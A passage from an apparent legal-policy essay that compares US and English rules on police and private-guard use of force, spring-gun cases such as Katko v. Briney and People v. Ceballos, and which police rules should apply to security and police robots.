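- **Necessity.** Officers should try non-violent means first, as far as possible. They may use force only if other means have failed or offer no promise of success.
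- **Proportionality.** The force must be in proportion to the seriousness of the offence and the lawful aim, and officers must keep injury to a minimum.
- **Firearms.** Officers may use guns only against a grave danger to life or of serious injury, and only when less extreme means are insufficient. They may kill intentionally only when that is strictly unavoidable to protect life.
- **Warning.** Before firing, officers must identify themselves and give a clear warning, with enough time for the person to respond. They may skip this if it would create an undue risk or would clearly be pointless.

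The US constitutional rule is looser on warnings, because *Garner* requires only "some warning" where feasible and does not mention time to obey. This omission matters more for machines than for people, because a robot could play a warning and use force half a second later, before anybody could understand it. Its designer would have to build in a pause and decide its length. A recorded warning in one language also does little for someone who speaks another or cannot hear.

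A University of Chicago human rights clinic compared the policies of the 20 largest US cities with international standards in 2020 and found that none fully met them. But some US rules have moved towards requiring that force be necessary. Of the 100 policies that Sutton and Dahir examined, 48% had adopted some version of a "necessary" standard that goes beyond *Graham*. Albuquerque's policy expressly holds officers to a higher standard than *Graham* does.

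In England and Wales, statutes allow police to use reasonable force to prevent crime or make an arrest, and disproportionate force is not reasonable. Force used under the powers in the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 must also be necessary. Under the Human Rights Act, a killing by police must have been absolutely necessary for one of a few listed purposes, such as defending someone from violence. In a criminal trial, an officer who honestly but wrongly believed that a suspect had a gun is entitled to have the jury judge the force as if the belief were true, even if the mistake was unreasonable. In a civil claim, the belief must also be reasonable. The civil test would be easier to apply to a machine, since a court could ask whether relying on its detector was reasonable but would struggle to say what the machine honestly believed.

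### The dispute over the chart

Critics of the continuum object that real encounters do not escalate in steps. In May 2024, a sheriff's deputy in Florida shot Roger Fortson, a US airman, three seconds after Fortson opened his front door holding a legally owned gun at his side. That is too little time to work through a chart. But the case does not clearly favour the critics, because Fortson was not attacking anyone, and a firm habit of linking force to what a person is doing might have given the deputy a reason to wait. The deputy's department, which had adopted the *Graham* standard, found that he had violated it and dismissed him. Prosecutors charged him with manslaughter.

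The charts also differ between departments. William Terrill, Eugene Paoline and Jason Ingram surveyed a random sample of more than 1,000 US agencies for a 2011 study, which Sutton and Dahir summarise. Over 80% of the agencies that replied used some kind of continuum, but they had adapted it in many ways, and there was no evidence that any version worked better than another. Mourtgos and colleagues report more than 100 different orderings in use. For instance, some departments place pepper spray below a punch and others place it above.

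Mourtgos and colleagues also tested whether officers behave as though the levels exist. They collected every incident of non-lethal force at one large city agency in 2018, more than 700 in all. If the levels were real, officers would tend to use higher-ranked tools against people who resisted more. Resistance explained a substantial part of the type of force officers chose. But pepper spray scored below physical force such as pushing and punching, although the agency's chart ranked it higher. Hands, batons and Tasers scored almost the same. The researchers concluded that departments should give up the charts and train officers in the legal standard.

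That conclusion goes further than the data. The study covers one agency, and it measures when officers use a tool, which may differ from how badly the tool hurts people. A department could soundly rank its weapons by injury rates even though its officers don't currently follow that order. The findings also cover only the middle of the ladder, so they give no reason to doubt that talking is milder than a baton, or that a baton is milder than a gun. For a machine, they are mainly a reason to merge similar kinds of force into one tier unless somebody can show that they differ.

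Another objection to continuums is legal. An officer can violate the chart and still act lawfully, because the chart is not the constitutional test, but the injured person's lawyer will probably show it to the jury anyway. Police organisations that oppose continuums would rather train officers in the standard courts will use to judge them.

Defenders of detailed rules reply that such a standard gives officers very little guidance in advance. Justice O'Connor, dissenting in *Tennessee v. Garner* (1985), wrote that the majority's rule on dangerous suspects did not tell police which objects, from guns and knives to baseball bats and rope, would justify deadly force. She expected a growing number of lawsuits over split-second decisions. O'Connor wanted to give officers more freedom to shoot, but reformers who want to give them less have made much the same point. Michael Smith, who reviewed the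 research after the killing of George Floyd, found the Supreme Court's rules too vague to guide police meaningfully.

Osagie Obasogie and Zachary Newman studied the force policies of the 75 largest US cities and found that every one referred to reasonableness, while only 17% required proportionality and 31% required officers to exhaust alternatives first. They identified a circular effect. Courts often defer to police policy when they decide what is reasonable, so if the policy only repeats the word "reasonable", the police end up defining the constitutional limit on their own conduct. Something similar could happen with robots if manufacturers write the industry's standards and courts treat compliance as proof of reasonable care.

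### What departments use instead

Many departments have replaced the ladder with a force-options policy, which lists the available tools and attaches conditions to each without putting them in a single order. Following advice from the National Institute of Justice, 47% of the cities in Sutton and Dahir's review limit Taser use to three five-second cycles. In Saint Paul, after three cycles the officer must treat the weapon as ineffective and consider another option. Indianapolis counts each baton blow as a separate use of force that needs its own justification.

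In 2016 the Police Executive Research Forum, an American organisation of police leaders, published its Critical Decision Model, adapted from one that British police already used. The officer collects information, assesses the threat and the risks, considers what the law and department policy allow, chooses among the options, then acts and reassesses. The cycle starts again whenever something changes. The model treats time as something an officer can often gain by moving back, getting behind cover or keeping a person talking. Gaining time in these ways is the core of most de-escalation training. In Graham's case, waiting a few minutes would have been enough for Connor to hear from the shop.

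Eleven police organisations, including the International Association of Chiefs of Police, published the National Consensus Policy in 2017. According to Mourtgos and colleagues, it strongly discourages continuums and lets officers choose a level of force under the objective reasonableness standard. It also imposes duties on officers, such as providing medical care and stopping a colleague who uses excessive force. In 2020, the organisations added a ban on neck holds that restrict blood flow, except where deadly force is authorised.

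American cities have agreed on some of these rules much faster than on others. Sutton and Dahir compared their results with a 2015–2016 dataset that covers 89 of the same cities:

| Rule in the written policy | 2015–2016 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Officers must step in against a colleague's excessive force | 29% | 93% |
| No chokeholds, unless deadly force is authorised | 22% | 92% |
| Officers must try de-escalation before force | 31% | 79% |
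| Deadly force is a last resort | no comparison | 54% |
| Force must be necessary and proportionate | no comparison | 48% |
| No pepper spray on handcuffed or passive people | no comparison | 41% |
| Officers may draw a gun only if deadly force is authorised | no comparison | 27% |

Departments found it easier to agree on banning a particular hold than on a general standard for force. These bans are also the easiest rules to apply to a robot, because an engineer can check whether it ever presses on a person's neck without first deciding what counts as reasonable force.

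### Do stricter rules reduce force?

Written policies do not show what officers do in practice. Sutton and Dahir coded 11,634 pages of regulations but did not measure how officers used force, and they call for more research on whether the policies save lives. They do expect some rules to work almost mechanically. For example, an officer whose gun is still in the holster is less likely to fire it too early.

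The evidence on limiting deadly force is old but encouraging. In 1972, New York City tightened its rules on shooting and set up a board to review every shot. The criminologist James Fyfe, a former police lieutenant, found that officers fired their guns roughly 30% less often afterwards. Because the city introduced the rules and the board together, his study cannot separate their effects.

For lesser force, Terrill and Paoline later compared 3,340 incidents from three US departments whose policies differed in strictness. Officers under the most restrictive policy used force less readily than those under the more permissive ones. But departments also differ in their training, supervision and crime, and no one assigned the policies at random. The stricter rules could explain the result, but so could a more cautious department that both wrote a stricter rule and hired calmer officers.

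In the best-designed study, Robin Engel and colleagues evaluated a de-escalation course for police in Louisville, Kentucky, built around the Critical Decision Model. The police trained their patrol divisions one after another in random order during 2019, so that the researchers could compare trained divisions with those still waiting. After the training, force incidents fell by about 28%, injuries to members of the public by 26% and injuries to officers by 36%. The drop in officer injuries is especially important because a common objection to de-escalation is that hesitation gets police hurt.

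This result is also limited because it comes from a single department with only a handful of divisions and uses counts based on officers' reports of their own use of force. The training also did not fix everything in Louisville. The US Justice Department concluded in 2023 that the city's police had a pattern of using excessive force, although in 2025, under a new administration, it announced that it would rescind those findings.

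The Louisville study does not show that a robot with the same decision model would use less force. The course changed how people handled fear, anger and time pressure, which a robot may not have in a comparable form. The studies of written rules may be more relevant, since a machine's rules can directly limit what it does. An officer can forget or ignore a policy, but a motor controller that works as designed can cap a robot's pushing force every time.

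### The choice for a machine's designer

A fixed ladder appeals to engineers because they can write it as a table in software. Each row lists what the robot has detected and the most it may do in response. Engineers can test every row before the robot leaves the factory and show an inspector the results. After an incident, investigators can use the log to check whether the robot stayed within that limit.

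A robot can follow the table perfectly and still mistreat someone. The robot has played two requests to the stranger in the warehouse yard, who has neither answered nor left. On a typical police chart this counts as passive resistance, and officers may respond with their hands. A robot built on that chart could start pushing a person who is deaf, or who is having an insulin reaction like Graham's. Adding a row for medical emergencies would help only if the robot could recognise one, and several trained officers in Charlotte failed to recognise Graham's.

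The *Graham* factors produce a better answer here. The suspected offence is minor, the cameras show no threat, and the person is neither fleeing nor fighting, so the machine has almost no grounds for touching them. But someone has to recognise a threat and weigh it against everything else. A capable AI model could attempt that and might often judge well, but its maker could test it on thousands of staged encounters and still be unable to prove how it would respond to the next one. The courts also designed the standard for judging an act afterwards, with witnesses and plenty of time, whereas the machine would have to apply it beforehand.

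A designer can use both, as many police departments do. The ladder sets the most the agent may do in a given situation, and a judgement about necessity can only lower that limit. An error of judgement could then make the robot too passive, but could not take it above a tested limit. The limit would still depend on correct detection, so the rows that permit contact should require signs of danger and never silence alone. In the yard, the robot would keep talking, filming and calling for help, and a real thief would sometimes escape over the fence. The Supreme Court accepted the same consequence in *Garner*, where the suspect was in fact a burglar.

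## What private guards may do, and what a device may do in their absence

A private guard in the United States or in England and Wales generally has the same powers over a stranger as any other private person. The Supreme Court of California said in *People v. Zelinski* (1979) that store detectives and guards "have no more powers to enforce the law than other private persons". A guard who does more than talk and watch therefore needs one of four privileges: the owner's right to exclude, the citizen's power of arrest, the shopkeeper's privilege to detain, or self-defence.

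### The right to exclude

The occupier of land may decide who enters it and may have a guard enforce that decision, but the guard must normally speak before touching anybody. *The Privilege to Protect Property by Dangerous Barriers and Mechanical Devices* (Bohlen and Burns, 1926) sets out the US rule that the occupier must tell an intruder to stop before using any force, unless a warning would obviously be useless or would endanger people or property. Francis Bohlen later led the drafting of the first Restatement of Torts, the American Law Institute's summary of judge-made law, which is not itself law but which American courts often follow. The institute's *Model Penal Code*, a draft criminal statute from which many states have borrowed, also requires a request first, with similar exceptions.

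California's standard jury instruction adds two conditions that must be met before the owner may use reasonable force. The trespasser must have had a reasonable time to leave, and must appear to a reasonable person to threaten the property or the people on it. English judges developed a similar sequence of request, delay and force, but they do not require a threat.

Bohlen and Burns allow only the mildest force against a harmless intruder who does not resist. They cite an English case from 1754 in which a man put up a ladder in his neighbour's garden and refused to come down. The neighbour pleaded that he had shaken the ladder, overturned it and thrown the man to the ground, all "gently". The court rejected this justification. Under the Model Penal Code, nobody may remove a trespasser in a way that they know creates a substantial risk of serious injury, for instance by putting someone out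 of a moving vehicle. A robot that nudged a person towards a busy road or the edge of a loading dock could break the same rule while using very little force.

### Citizen's arrest

In California, a private person may arrest someone who commits or attempts any offence, even a minor one, in their presence. If they did not witness the offence, it must be a felony that somebody actually committed, though they need only reasonable cause to believe that the person they arrest did it. A police officer needs only probable cause to believe both that there was a felony and that the person committed it. If a guard and an officer each arrest someone because they reasonably but wrongly believe there has been a burglary, only the officer's arrest is lawful.

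The statute does not mention cameras. California courts have interpreted "presence" broadly, to cover what a person perceives through any of the senses, but it is unclear whether they would include an offence that an operator in another city watches on a robot's video feed.

In England and Wales, the power comes from section 24A of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984. It has three conditions:

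- **A serious enough offence.** The offence must be indictable, meaning one that can go to a Crown Court jury. Reasonable suspicion is enough while the offence is apparently in progress. Once it is over, somebody must actually have committed it.
- **A need to arrest.** The person making the arrest must reasonably believe it necessary to prevent injury, to prevent loss of or damage to property, or to stop the suspect making off before a constable can take over.
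- **No constable available.** It must appear to the person making the arrest that a constable could not reasonably do it instead.

The Serious Organised Crime and Police Act 2005 rewrote the constable's power of arrest at the same time. A constable may arrest someone for any offence, or for being about to commit one, but a private person in England may not arrest anyone for what they seem about to do.

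The rule about finished offences can make an arrest unlawful even when it looked sensible. In *R v Self* (1992), a store detective saw a man leave a shop with a bar of chocolate, and a passer-by helped to catch him. A jury acquitted the man of theft. The Court of Appeal then quashed his convictions for assaulting the people who had tried to arrest him, because without a theft they had no power to arrest him. The court applied an earlier version of the rule, but section 24A has the same wording on this point.

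Both systems require the arrester to hand the suspect over quickly. California law requires a private person to take the suspect to a magistrate or deliver them to a peace officer "without unnecessary delay". The English rule is similar, although the House of Lords decided in 1952 that store detectives could first take suspects back to the shop so that a manager could decide whether to prosecute.

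Georgia has gone further and abolished the general power of citizen's arrest. In February 2020, three white men in pickup trucks chased Ahmaud Arbery, a Black man who was running through their neighbourhood, and one of them shot him dead. They suspected him of burglary because he had been inside a house under construction, but there was no evidence he had taken anything. An early prosecutor on the case cited the state's 1863 citizen's arrest law as a reason not to charge them. A jury later convicted all three of murder, and of false imprisonment for using the trucks to cut off Arbery's path.

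Georgia's legislature repealed the old citizen's arrest law in 2021. Bystanders can generally no longer arrest people, but staff in shops and restaurants may still detain suspected thieves and customers who leave without paying. Licensed guards and private investigators may detain people in the course of their work, so a guard's licence now carries a power that a passer-by does not have. Anyone who detains a person must release them or contact the police within a reasonable time, and may not use deadly force merely to detain them.

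### Shops and self-defence

Shopkeepers in many US states may hold a suspected thief without making an arrest. Section 490.5 of California's Penal Code, reproduced by FindLaw, lets a merchant detain someone for a reasonable time to investigate in a reasonable manner, if the merchant has probable cause to believe the person is stealing goods. The privilege extends to the merchant's guards, who may use reasonable non-deadly force, according to *Searching A Suspect Under The Merchant’s Privilege Rule*, a lesson for California guards from 247 Guard Training. The privilege would not cover a guard in a warehouse yard who had no reason to think anyone had taken merchandise.

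In *Zelinski*, the Supreme Court of California considered the limits of the privilege. Detectives at a Los Angeles-area department store saw Virginia Zelinski put a blouse in her purse, arrested her outside, searched her and found heroin in a pill bottle. The court held that the arrest was lawful but the search was not. Someone who makes a citizen's arrest in California may take the suspect's weapons, but the detectives should have held the purse until the police came. The legislature has since let merchants make a limited search of bags, but not of clothes a person is wearing.

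The court also reasoned that a shop acts for itself when it recovers its goods and lets the suspect go, but uses the state's power to coerce when it holds the suspect for prosecution. The judges therefore applied the state constitution's limits on searches and excluded the heroin. A 1982 ballot measure largely removed exclusion of evidence as a remedy. England and Wales have no separate shopkeeper's privilege, so shops there rely mainly on section 24A.

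In most guards' work, self-defence is the only one of the four privileges that can justify deadly force, and then only against a threat of death or serious injury. In both California and England, anybody may use reasonable force to protect themselves or another person from an unlawful attack, so a guard who is kicked by an intruder can fight back. But a robot is property, and if an intruder kicks it, its owner can rely only on the narrower rules for protecting property, unless a person is also in danger.

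### A shorter ladder

| Step | US police officer | Guard in California | Guard in England and Wales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold someone briefly to investigate | Reasonable suspicion of a crime | Suspected shoplifters only, on probable cause | No separate power |
| Check for weapons | Lawful stop, and reasonable suspicion that the person is armed and dangerous | After an arrest | No general power |
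| Arrest for a serious crime that is over | Probable cause | The crime must really have happened, with reasonable cause to suspect this person | The crime must really have happened, with reasonable suspicion, a need to arrest and no constable available |
| Keep the person afterwards | Until a judge reviews the arrest, ordinarily within 48 hours | Only until handover to police or a magistrate | Only until handover to police or a magistrate |

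Outside a shop, a guard has almost no lawful step between conversation and arrest. A police officer who is unsure about someone can hold them for a few minutes to find out, but a guard who does so risks a claim for false imprisonment. A robot's owner may want the robot to have this power, so that when its software detects something odd, it can keep the person there until a human can look. Guards usually keep watching and call the police, who can lawfully make the stop. Section 24A in effect requires a guard, like any private person, to leave an arrest to the police if a constable could reasonably make it.

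Licensing mostly adds duties, not powers. California requires guards who work for security contractors to pass a criminal background check and register with the state. They must take 40 hours of training, including eight on arrest and the use of force that they complete before their first assignment, while the state's police recruits train for at least 664 hours. Guards need a separate permit to carry a gun. In England and Wales, it is a crime to work as a contract guard without a licence from the Security Industry Authority, though companies can usually employ their own guards without one. The course for door staff at pubs and clubs covers physical intervention, but the basic course for security guards does not. Both schemes cover people, so a patrol robot can start work without any official test of what it does when somebody refuses to leave.

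### Two spring guns

All these privileges assume that a person is there to use them. Owners who could not be present have sometimes set a spring gun, which fires when somebody opens a door or trips a wire. It is the closest precedent for an unattended machine that uses force. *The Spring Shotgun Case, and What it Tells Us About Security Robots* (Meyerowitz, 2019) compares security robots with the spring gun in the best-known American case.

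Bertha and Edward Briney owned an empty farmhouse in Iowa. Over about ten years, intruders broke its windows and took household items. The Brineys boarded up the house and put up "no trespass" signs. In June 1967 they fixed a 20-gauge shotgun to an iron bed and ran a wire from the trigger to the bedroom doorknob. Edward first aimed it at stomach height, but lowered it to the legs at Bertha's suggestion. Nobody outside could see the gun, and no sign mentioned it. Edward later said he had set it up because he was "mad and tired of being tormented", but had not meant to injure anyone.

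Five weeks later, Marvin Katko, who worked at a petrol station, came to collect old bottles and fruit jars. He had hunted in the area for years and thought the house was abandoned. When he opened the bedroom door, the shot blew away much of his lower leg. He spent 40 days in hospital, pleaded guilty to a minor theft and paid a $50 fine. He then sued, and a local jury awarded him $20,000 in compensation and $10,000 in punitive damages.

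The Iowa Supreme Court upheld the award in *Katko v. Briney* (1971), ruling that an owner may not protect an unoccupied building from trespassers and thieves with a device likely to kill or seriously injure them. The trial judge had told the jury that a spring gun could be lawful against violent felonies or when an intruder endangered human life. One justice dissented and, according to Casebriefs, thought the jury should have decided whether the Brineys intended to injure an intruder.

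California's leading case, *People v. Ceballos* (1974), was a criminal prosecution. Don Ceballos lived alone above his garage in San Anselmo and sometimes slept in it. After some tools were stolen, he found marks on the garage door where somebody had tried to force it. He mounted a loaded .22 pistol inside, aimed at the centre of the doors and wired to fire when one of them opened a few inches. Two days later, while he was out, two unarmed boys came back to finish the break-in. One of them, who was 16, removed the lock with a crowbar and started to open the door, and the pistol shot him in the face. A jury convicted Ceballos of assault with a deadly weapon, and the Supreme Court of California unanimously upheld the conviction.

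### The owner's argument

Ceballos's defence had a simple structure:

1. If I had been there, I could lawfully have shot the burglar.
2. I may do through a device whatever I may lawfully do myself.
3. Therefore, my device was lawful.

*Spring Guns*, a section of a criminal law treatise, explains why people have found this persuasive. If the law lets an occupant use deadly force, it may not seem to matter whether the occupant or an "agent" pulls the trigger. The device could also be especially valuable to someone who is frail or cannot shoot, because it stops an intruder before any confrontation.

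The court held that Ceballos could not lawfully have shot Stephen even if he had been there. Read literally, California's statute let people kill to prevent any felony, but the judges limited it to "forcible and atrocious" crimes, such as murder, rape and robbery, in which human life is usually at risk. Burglary had belonged on that list when it meant breaking into a home at night, but California's modern offence also covered walking into a shop in the daytime with intent to steal. The judges thought it would be absurd to let a store detective kill someone for that. They held that a burglary justifies deadly force only if it threatens death or serious injury, or reasonably appears to. Ceballos had set the gun because he would be away, and with nobody there except the two boys, the burglary endangered no one.

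The court was stricter on this point than the Restatement, which allowed deadly force to stop someone breaking into a dwelling if nothing else would work. Some other states were even more lenient. Bohlen and Burns describe a 1909 Alabama case in which a burglar shot by a spring gun in a store could not recover damages.

The court also rejected the idea that a device may do whatever its owner may do, at least in criminal cases. Other American courts had largely accepted it, provided the intruder was in fact someone the owner could lawfully have killed. The Californian judges objected that this made guilt a matter of luck. An owner who rigged a pistol to a garage door would be guilty if it hit a child looking for a ball but not if it hit a murderer, although the owner had done the same thing in both cases.

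They gave three further reasons, all about what a device lacks:

- **It cannot tell people apart.** A spring gun endangers children, firefighters and police officers as well as burglars. In a 1923 Virginia case, one killed a policeman who was trying a shop door, and an appeal court upheld the shopkeeper's conviction for murder.
- **It gives no warning.** A person at the scene would often have to tell the intruder to stop before using force.
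- **It cannot hold back.** Someone who is present may realise that deadly force is unnecessary, but these devices are "without mercy or discretion".

The last reason explains why the law treats a spring gun's mistakes differently from a person's. A householder who reasonably mistakes a harmless visitor for a dangerous burglar may have a defence, and so may an owner whose human guard makes the mistake, but the owner of a spring gun does not. In *State v. Green* (1921), South Carolina's highest court pointed out that a householder must actually believe in the danger and have good grounds for that belief. Bohlen and Burns consider this a real protection for innocent people, because a person on the spot might see what was really happening unless the circumstances would fool everybody. A spring gun removes that chance, so its owner bears the risk of every mistake.

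The two scholars were less sure about an occupied house at night. An innocent visitor is so unlikely there that they thought the owner might resemble someone who shoots at a murderous attacker and accidentally hits a bystander. They admitted that no court had accepted the comparison.

In 1820 an English court refused damages to a man shot by a spring gun while trespassing in a wood where he knew such guns were set. The public outcry led Parliament to ban them in 1827. The current ban, in the Offences against the Person Act 1861, covers any spring gun, man trap or "other engine" calculated to kill or cause grievous bodily harm, if it is set with the necessary intent. It exempts devices that protect a dwelling house between sunset and sunrise.

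Courts have not tested whether a robot is an "engine". In *R v Munks* (1963), the Court of Criminal Appeal decided that the word meant a mechanical contrivance and did not cover a man's electrified windows. In *R v Cockburn* (2008), the Court of Appeal applied it to a spiked metal object that would swing at anyone who opened a shed door. A robot with a moving arm seems closer to the spiked object than to the electrified windows.

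### Devices that do less harm

Barbed wire can also injure an intruder when the owner is away, yet it is generally lawful. The Restatement protects the user of a device that is neither intended nor likely to cause death or serious injury from claims by deliberate intruders, if three conditions hold:

- The device is reasonably necessary to protect the property.
- Using that particular device is reasonable in the circumstances.
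- The device is customary for the purpose, or the owner takes reasonable care to make it known to probable intruders.

The Model Penal Code's conditions are nearly the same, and Tennessee has enacted its own version (Counsel Stack, *Tenn. Code Ann. § 39-11-616*). The device must not be "designed to cause or known to create a substantial risk" of death or serious bodily harm. LawShelf notes that the Code is stricter than the traditional rule, which allowed a device to use the force its owner could lawfully have used in person. A spring gun would fail the Code's test for protecting property even if it happened to stop a murderer.

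The law sometimes lets an owner do more with a mild device than in person. An owner standing at the boundary could not scratch a harmless trespasser without warning, but may put up a fence that scratches one. Bohlen and Burns defend this on the grounds that an owner cannot patrol the whole boundary, the injuries are minor, and people can see the fence or know that such fences are common. In *Quigley v. Clough* (1899), a Massachusetts court rejected a claim by someone hurt on barbed wire that a landowner had put up to stop people taking a short cut. An English court reached a similar result in 1857, after a tripwire set off a loud explosion that threw a trespasser down and slightly injured his face. The claim failed because he had not shown that the device was calculated to kill or seriously injure.

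These rules are harder to apply to a patrol robot than to a fence. The robot's speaker and lights are easy to defend, as the exploding tripwire was. A robot that pushes people is harder to defend, because it moves towards them, whereas a person has to walk into a fence. Its use of force is also harder to justify as necessary. Part of the case for barbed wire is that nobody can watch the whole boundary, but a robot with a camera and a data link can report the problem to a human. Patrol robots are not yet customary in most places, so an owner who wanted the protection of the device rules would have to warn people that the robot may use force. A sign that said only "robot on patrol" would probably not be enough.

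Bohlen and Burns found no case about a dangerous barrier across a prepared entrance, such as a gateway, but thought the owner should be liable to a lawful visitor who did not know about it. An early delivery driver could be such a visitor, entering by the gate without ever touching the fence. Blocking the way out also confines people. According to the Hawaii State Legislature's *Commentary on §703-306*, that section, which is based on the Model Penal Code, allows people to be confined to protect property only until they can safely be released, unless they are under arrest. A robot that relied on such a rule would have to keep checking whether it could safely move aside.

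### Would a robot that can see and speak be different?

Ceballos's pistol responded only to the movement of a door, while security robots have far more information. Meyerowitz describes a promotional video in which two of them approach a hooded man who is looking through windows, and a drone follows him when he runs away. Some of the court's reasons clearly do not apply to machines like these.

Such a robot can satisfy the duty to warn almost completely if it waits long enough and the person can understand it. It can also start with very little force and stop when the person leaves, whereas a bullet's force cannot be adjusted. California now has a separate statute against booby traps, defined as concealed or camouflaged devices designed to cause great bodily injury. A clearly visible robot with a speaker would not usually meet that definition.

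Whether a robot harms people indiscriminately depends partly on how well it can tell them apart. A good detector will usually distinguish a firefighter in uniform from a teenager with a crowbar, but it will do worse with an off-duty employee or a neighbour's child, who may look exactly like a trespasser. Engineers can measure these errors before they give the robot any power to touch people. Such testing also weakens the court's complaint about luck. If an owner has tested a robot and chosen its limits, a court can judge that decision by the risk known at the time, even if the outcome in one case was unlucky.

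The claim that the owner could have used deadly force in person failed because the burglary endangered nobody, and better perception does not change that. A robot guarding an empty building makes it easier to verify that nobody is in danger, which makes deadly force harder to justify. The argument for a modern robot therefore supports lesser force at most.

The court's concern about losing the chance that a person would recognise a mistake is the hardest of its reasons to assess, because it can mean two things. If the concern is accuracy, a robot that notices more mistakes than a tired guard could satisfy it, and current AI models can take in details that no programmer listed. A fair test would have to look specifically at the cases a human would have caught and the machine missed, because a robot could be more accurate overall and still shove a confused old man whom any guard would have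 recognised as lost.

But the court also mentioned mercy. A householder who is entitled to use force may decide at the last moment not to, and making a device more accurate does not enable it to make that decision. An owner can program restraint, for instance by forbidding the robot to touch anyone who appears to be a child. That is worth doing, but the owner makes the choice months earlier, without knowing anything about the person at the door.

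*Green* also requires that somebody actually believe in the danger. The Model Penal Code's self-defence section, which Open Casebook reprints, likewise depends on what the "actor believes". An owner asleep at home believes nothing about the stranger in the yard, and no court has said whether a classifier's output could count instead. A remote operator who studies the video before deciding would hold a belief in the ordinary sense. Human approval might therefore satisfy this requirement better than a sharper camera, if the operator can see enough to notice a mistake.

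Until courts decide such cases, the older rules leave most of the risk with the owner. The Restatement protects the owner of a mild device only when it injures a deliberate intruder. If a robot pushed everyone the hypothetical "99% accurate" detector flagged, five in six of them would be innocent, and the owner would have no such protection for injuries to them.

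## Which police rules carry over to a robot

The simplest way to regulate a police robot would be to give it the rules that officers already follow. Isaacs and colleagues call this regulatory parity and point out that a legislature could enact it in a short bill. When they wrote in 2023, there were almost no rules specifically for police ground robots. They think parity suits most rules that restrain the police. It often fails for rules that give officers extra leeway, because many of those are justified by the danger officers face.

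### Constraining rules and empowering rules

A constraining rule, such as the warrant requirement for searching a home, limits what police may do to people. An empowering rule, such as the one that lets an officer frisk someone, gives police extra latitude. Some rules do both. For example, police may hold a suspect, but only for as long as the purpose of the stop requires.

Rules that constrain police exist to protect people from harm, and an arbitrary search harms a person no less when a robot carries it out. Rules that empower police exist for other reasons. Society regards certain jobs, such as arresting criminals, as proper work for the police, and officers do this work in danger and under stress, with seconds to decide. Neither reason automatically applies to a robot. People who accept an officer on patrol may object to a robot on the same street, and an operator in a control room is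 not in danger.

Isaacs and colleagues would therefore ask three questions before applying a police rule to a robot:

1. Do we want robots to do this job at all?
2. Is there a reason to give a robot the same latitude as a human officer?
3. Do the harms that the existing rules address also arise when a robot acts?

If the answer to the third question is yes, they see a strong case for keeping the rules. For some familiar US rules, their answers come out roughly like this:

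| Rule for officers | Main reason for it | For a robot |
|---|---|---|
| They need reasonable suspicion to stop someone | Prevents arbitrary detention | Keep |
| A stop may last only as long as its purpose requires | Prevents needlessly long detention | Keep |
| They may frisk someone they reasonably think is armed and dangerous | Protects the officer | Little reason to extend it |
| They need a warrant to search a home | Protects privacy | Keep |
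| They may quickly check a home for other people during an arrest | Protects the officer and others there | Perhaps only if others may be present |
| They must warn suspects of their rights before questioning them in custody | Prevents coercion | Keep |
| They may use force on someone who shoots at them | Protects the officer | Not to protect the robot |

Qualified immunity is an important empowering rule that may carry over to robots without anybody deciding that it should. It protects US officers from paying damages unless they violated a right that was already "clearly established", which usually means that a court had already ruled on nearly identical facts. Isaacs and colleagues cite the case of a man who was sitting with his arms raised when police released a dog on him. An earlier case had established that police may not do this to someone lying down, but a federal appeals court held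 that the earlier case was too different. Each new robot will create situations that no court has ruled on, so an officer who misuses one could escape liability.

### Stops and frisks

Police robots do not yet stop people on their own, and Isaacs and colleagues doubt that they should. People's willingness to accept a stop depends partly on whether they trust whoever stops them, and a robot's appearance or way of speaking could weaken that trust. Lawmakers might forbid stops by robots, or allow them only under a human officer's supervision.

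If lawmakers did allow robots to stop people, the ordinary time limit could restrict a robot more than it restricts an officer. An officer can question someone, check a document and let them go, but a robot that has to hold someone until an officer drives across town spends most of the stop waiting. After *Rodriguez*, a court might well ask what the police were doing during that time to resolve their suspicion.

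The frisk is the clearest example of a police power that does not carry over to a robot, as the law professor Ric Simmons argues in *Terry in the Age of Automated Police Officers* (2020), because a robot's operator can be miles away from the suspect and so out of danger. The same reasoning applies to *Pennsylvania v. Mimms* (1977), in which the Supreme Court let police order any lawfully stopped driver out of the car, mainly because a seated driver could reach for a hidden weapon.

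However, the *Terry* opinion also mentions the safety of other people nearby. Suppose a robot stops someone on a crowded station platform and there are good grounds to suspect a gun. The passengers are in danger even though no officer is, and an officer will eventually have to take over. The robot therefore has a reason to act, but it could do something other than a pat-down. It could tell passengers to move away and leave the search to the arriving officer, who would have the usual grounds for it.

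A robot might also look for the gun without touching anyone. Some scholars expect future police robots to carry millimetre-wave scanners, which can detect objects under clothing. A scanner could find a pistol from several metres away, but it could also reveal a medical device or anything else in the person's pockets. To stay within the limits of a frisk, it would have to show the operator only weapons. Otherwise, police could end up routinely searching everybody under a power that courts created to protect officers.

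### Searching a home

Isaacs and colleagues would probably not let robots search homes routinely, because sending one in is a show of force. They would reserve robots for cases where one has a particular advantage, such as a house in which the suspect may have set traps. But if the alternative is a team of armed officers coming through the door, the people inside might well prefer a robot, which will not panic and shoot someone who reaches for a phone.

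The quick check during an arrest comes from *Maryland v. Buie* (1990), which lets officers look for anyone who might attack them. The danger to officers is a weaker reason when only a robot is inside, so the check might then require grounds to believe that somebody else is there. But robots currently can't complete an arrest, and officers usually follow them in. When they do, the original reason applies in full.

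Holding robots to the same warrant requirement as police officers may not be enough. An officer walking through a flat remembers some of what is there, while a robot can record every shelf and letter for software to search later. It may also have sensors that no officer has. Unless there is consent, Isaacs and colleagues would require a warrant for a robot to enter a home and for some uses outside it, such as thermal imaging. They would also make the recordings harder to access as data about any one person accumulates.

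### A person who shoots at the robot

In *Policing Police Robots*, Joh (2016) imagines a suspect who starts shooting at the police robot holding them. If the target were an officer, deadly force would normally be lawful. Isaacs and colleagues say that gunfire at a robot hardly justifies using force on the person.

Joh is less certain. She reasons that if robots are only property, police robots should not be allowed to defend themselves, because the law values life over property. But she notes a debate about whether the law should protect robots from cruelty as it protects animals, and thinks a robot might be allowed to use proportionate, non-lethal force to avoid destruction if a human authorised it.

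Neither view supports killing someone to save a machine, so the disagreement is about milder force. Ordinary law partly settles this, because it allows some force to protect property and lets officers arrest someone for wrecking a police robot. A robot's owner can therefore justify some protection without a theory of robot rights. Mild force may not help against a person with a gun, though, and driving the robot away will often be more sensible.

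The answer can change when bystanders are nearby, because bullets that miss the robot may hit them. Police may then have grounds for deadly force for the usual reason, that someone's life is in danger. But the robot has attracted the gunfire, and the danger may end if it leaves. This raises the question, left open in *Barnes*, of how to judge force when police helped create the danger. A reasonable rule for designers would be to count only danger to people, and to make the robot retreat first whenever that would make them safer.

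### Can a machine afford to wait?

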